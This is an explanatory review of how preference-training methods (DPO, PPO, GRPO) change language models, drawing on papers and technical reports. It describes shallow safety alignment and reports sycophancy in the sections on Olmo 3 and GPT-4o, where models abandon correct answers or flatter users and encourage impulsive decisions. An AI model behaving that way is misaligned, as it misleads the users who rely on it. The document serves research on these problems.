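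In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pre-trained versions. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions and computed the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token. For both models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. This agrees with how the trained models usually answered these instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

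They suggest that RLHF has few opportunities to change the later tokens of a harmful answer because a policy that has learned to open with a refusal rarely generates one. For supervised fine-tuning, they point out that people don't naturally write responses that start harmfully and then refuse. Both models had been through more than one kind of training, so the measurement can't show how much of the pattern comes from preference training.

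*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that DPO also changes late tokens little, even though its loss includes every token of a fixed dispreferred response. The paper assumes that once a response has begun, its earlier tokens largely determine what comes next, and proves that under this assumption the gradients at late positions are small whatever the training objective. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to the token-by-token loss that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO share.

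The 2026 proof concerns an update made from the base model, so it doesn't establish where a long training run ends. The concentration in the first few tokens is also not inevitable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety with rewards that a program can verify, and reports that divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but remained very low on general ones. High divergence at later tokens shows only that the model's predictions there have changed, so the model may still be able to produce the original text.

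### Which weights change under DPO, PPO and GRPO

Larger models show the same pattern of small weight changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training and counted the weights that stayed the same:

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
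| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. The PPO and GRPO models were trained mainly on mathematics and reasoning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

"Unchanged" here means that a weight's stored value differed by no more than 0.00001. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase smaller changes. The results are therefore compatible with the GPT-2 study, in which every weight moved slightly.

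Lee and colleagues guessed that the KL penalty keeps weight changes small. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with GRPO and found that 69.8% of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the training responses mattered much more. DPO left only about 7% of weights unchanged in Zephyr 7B, whose developers hadn't first fine-tuned it on similar data. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% unchanged. Some of these comparisons use public models that may also differ in other training settings, but whether a model was trained with DPO or reinforcement learning doesn't explain the pattern.

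Mukherjee and colleagues also asked whether different algorithms change the same weights. They compared a DPO run with a run of PRIME, an online reinforcement learning method that rewards individual reasoning steps, starting both from the same model. PRIME also changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. This suggests some common structure, but part of the overlap may come from rounding. Bfloat16 values are closer together near zero (about 0.000015 apart near 0.002), so under any training method, small weights will show more changes than large ones. The overlap also includes any weights that the two methods changed in opposite directions.

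Although the changes were sparse, they weren't confined to a few directions. In the DPO and GRPO models, the changes to each weight matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This seems to conflict with *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), which describes DPO as adding a steering vector to the model's activations. Both can be true, because a high-rank change to the weights may still shift activations in roughly one direction on a particular kind of prompt, as happened with toxic prompts in GPT-2.

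It's less clear that a single vector describes DPO in general. The argument starts from the link between the margin and the two tokens' unembeddings, which *MetaSteer* (2026) states for one fixed pair of tokens at one prompt. The difference between the unembeddings changes with the pair, so a dataset with many kinds of preference needn't push activations in a common direction.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that the methods differ internally, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*. They treated each model as a network of connections between its components and estimated how much removing each connection would change the loss. They made these estimates before and after training, on mathematics problems that both versions of the model solved. They report that PPO and GRPO made the connections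 stronger on average and spread importance over more of them, while DPO's effects were weak or inconsistent.

The numbers are less clear-cut. On the MATH dataset, GRPO raised the average strength in DeepSeekMath by 4% to 19%, depending on how much of each answer Zhang and colleagues analysed, while the changes under DPO in Qwen2.5 ranged from −4% to +2%. But on College Math, the average strength in the same GRPO model fell in three of four measurements. Kurtosis, one of their measures of how far a few connections dominate, moved in the same direction under DPO as under GRPO in every reported MATH measurement. They also used a different starting model for DPO than for PPO or GRPO, so the differences they found could come from the models or their training data instead of the algorithms.

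## Evidence from released models

Technical reports on released models describe preference training at full scale, with the settings developers kept after trying others. They also describe side effects serious enough to need a fix.

### Llama 3 and the tokens that both responses share

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by DPO. In each round, people compared responses from recent versions of the model, and DPO used mainly the newest comparisons, so the training was closer to semi-online than to offline DPO. Meta also tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. The report gives no scores for this comparison, so the claim is hard to weigh against the controlled comparisons from the same year in which PPO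 outperformed DPO.

One of Meta's two changes to the DPO loss was to leave out the special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends. Including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that this happens because the tokens appear in both the preferred and dispreferred responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

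The analysis of single training steps suggests a more exact explanation. When the same token follows identical text in both responses, DPO's upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel. But the token that ends a message follows different text in each response, so DPO trains the model to stop after the preferred response and continue after the dispreferred one. Continuing after a finished answer could produce repetition. If the tendency to stop spread to unfinished text, it would cut answers short.

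The other change was an SFT term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, partly to prevent that response's log-probability from falling. The term's strength depends on whether it sums or averages the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, which Meta doesn't specify. With β at 0.1, DPO's own push on the preferred response starts at 0.05. If the SFT term uses the sum, its push is already four times as large at the first step. If it uses the average, its push is only about 0.0007 for a response of 284 tokens, the average length in Meta's preference data. DPO's push would fall to that level only after the margin had grown by about 50 nats.

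*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, describes nearly the opposite mask. In a DPO stage for formatting, the developers computed the loss only on the format-specific parts of each response, so that training wouldn't penalise valid reasoning in a badly formatted answer.

### Tülu 3 and the cost of PPO

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports more of the comparisons behind its choices. Ai2 trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with several algorithms and averaged each resulting model's benchmark scores. The SFT model averaged 55.7 before this training.

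| Algorithm | Runs | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model, and Ai2 adopted it. But Ai2 ran it six times and ordinary DPO only once, for three epochs. One of the six runs gave the worst score in the table. Cutting length-normalised DPO's training from three epochs to one, with the other settings unchanged, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. Tuning may therefore explain the result as well as length normalisation does. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng and colleagues found that length normalisation significantly helped DPO in only one of their settings, where the preference data strongly favoured longer responses.

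Later in development, Ai2 compared DPO with PPO on the same prompts, using a reward model trained on the DPO pairs. PPO scored slightly lower on average and used about 14 times as much machine time (about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about 4 hours on one for DPO). Ai2 hadn't tuned the reward model and thought PPO might improve with more work, so the choice of DPO was partly about saving machine time.

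Before DPO training, Ai2 computed and stored the reference model's log-probabilities for every response in the dataset, then removed the model from memory. This was possible because the reference model affects the DPO loss only through two fixed numbers per pair, its log-probabilities for the preferred and dispreferred responses.

After DPO, Ai2 used PPO for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each response and rewards only correct ones. The tasks were mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6, but the average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the safety score fell from 89.0 to 88.3. These drops are small, but the reward did not measure safety, so only the KL penalty limited them.

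### Olmo 3 and pairs from a strong and a weak model

Ai2 changed how it labeled preference pairs for its next generation of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). To train the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, it had two other models answer each of 200,000 prompts. It always labeled the response from Qwen3 32B as preferred and the one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as dispreferred, without judging the individual responses.

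*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is worth imitating. In one experiment, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B learned from pairs of responses written by Qwen2.5 models with only 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with DPO and to 62.4 with SimPO.

Ai2 tested the same idea on a development version of Olmo 3 Think 7B, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the preferred responses, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This is good evidence that the contrast with the dispreferred responses helped.

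Preference training can improve a model even when the preferred answer is no more correct than the dispreferred one. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics pairs, covering all four combinations of correct and incorrect preferred and dispreferred answers. The best and worst combinations differed by only 1.1 points, and even pairs of two incorrect answers improved the model.

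Ai2 also ran the later stages separately and together on the 7B reasoning model:

| Test | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |

These scores come from one evaluation run each. The gains from DPO and reinforcement learning are nearly additive and appear on different tests, so one stage doesn't simply replace the other. The DPO model had lower entropy than the SFT model but solved more problems from the AIME mathematics exam when it had up to 32 attempts, so in this case the model hadn't lost its correct solutions when its distribution became more concentrated.

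Ai2 dropped the KL penalty in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. It calls this common practice and reports that it caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. With Tülu 3, Ai2 had found that models that moved further from their starting point usually had lower average scores. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a broader mixture of tasks, which may explain the difference.

Safety scores moved in different directions at different stages:

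| Model | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Preference training doesn't reliably make a model safer. When the stronger model's response is always labelled as preferred, DPO encourages refusing a harmful request only to the extent that the stronger model refuses more often than the weaker one.

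### A trait that no label mentioned

Labelling by source also made Olmo 3 Instruct 7B more likely to give up a correct answer when the user objected. An outside team found this because Ai2 had released its data and the model from each stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 11 different objections. It gave up correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

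The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with several turns, and in only 11 pairs did the user correct a fact, typically one that the model had missed in an earlier response. But Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues suspected that DPO had passed on this difference through ordinary responses, and tested the idea by retraining the SFT model on the pairs from these two models:

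- With the original labels, the rate was 35%.
- With the labels reversed, it was 0.6%.

The reversed run shows that DPO can nearly eliminate a behaviour even when none of the dispreferred responses contain it. The run isn't a practical remedy, because it trains the model to prefer the weaker model's answers. Across 15 models trained on responses from other pairs of models, the ratio between the two source models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the result.

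Six other contrastive losses, including IPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the preferred responses increased it less than half as much as DPO did. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. The source of the responses mattered more. In Tülu 3 8B, whose pairs came from many models and a judge, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models, sycophancy more than doubled.

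### DPO and reinforcement learning in the recipes of 2026

Llama 3 used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. In the open recipes of 2026, DPO more often comes before reinforcement learning or is left out. *WildTrace* (October 2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual components of post-training, while *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes reasoning models as going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

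The choice of training method depends partly on whether a program can check the answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage that applies a variant of GRPO directly to the SFT models. A program could check the answers to every training prompt, so the developers avoided using a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the updates. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning after SFT.

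DPO remains useful for tasks without such a check. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using it for writing, instruction following and safety, and reports that it helped most where people can tell good responses from bad but can't list what makes them good. To teach refusals, the team first tried human-written refusals as the preferred responses, then chose refusals that the SFT model had written under a special instruction. Before DPO begins, a model probably assigns higher probability to its own refusals than to human-written ones, so DPO needs to change the model less.

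The published settings vary more than the shared name "DPO" suggests:

| Model | Loss | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | DPO with SFT term | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.0000005 |
| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.0000002 |
| Index SLM (2026) | DPO | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

Tülu 3's β applies to the average log-probability per token. For two responses of 250 tokens each, it's equivalent to a β of 0.02 in ordinary DPO.

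Some developers use DPO to remove a specific fault. *Thomson* (2026) describes a second DPO stage that prepares a research assistant for reinforcement learning by targeting its habits of inventing sources and not using its search tools. Each pair contains two continuations of the same partly finished research from a decisive point. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports an experiment in which DPO with data built from only 2,000 reasoning tasks reduced the rate at which the model called tools it didn't have. On one test, the rate fell from 1.25% to zero, although a finite test can't show that the behaviour is gone.

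These recipes are weak evidence about causes, because developers change many things at once and mostly publish what worked. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, reports that its developers saved 16 versions of the model during post-training and tried many ways of merging them. The final model's behaviour therefore reflects the merging as well as the DPO loss.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss of accuracy that could easily have been mistaken for harm from the DPO loss. Its developers ran DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs and got a model less accurate than the SFT version. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a separate mechanism spreads the tokens evenly among them. With that mechanism on during DPO, 54% of tokens went to a different first-choice subnetwork than before, compared with 5% when it was off. The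 adjusted DPO stage improved response quality while preserving reasoning.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback.

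OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It says OpenAI trains these updates with SFT and then reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

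The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose a flattering answer scores −2 on the primary signal and +1 on user ratings, while an honest answer scores 0 on both. With all the weight on the primary signal and β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery over honesty by e⁻⁴, or 0.018. With equal weights, the flattering answer's total reward is −0.5, and training multiplies the odds by e⁻¹, or 0.37. The odds of flattery are therefore about 20 times higher with equal weights, although its score on the primary signal is the same.

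OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI suspects encouraged the sycophancy.

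Outsiders can't check this explanation the way Blank and colleagues checked Olmo 3, because OpenAI's account doesn't include reward weights, loss or log-probabilities. It also doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, which would show how much that signal contributed. OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking launches over sycophancy even when user trials look good.
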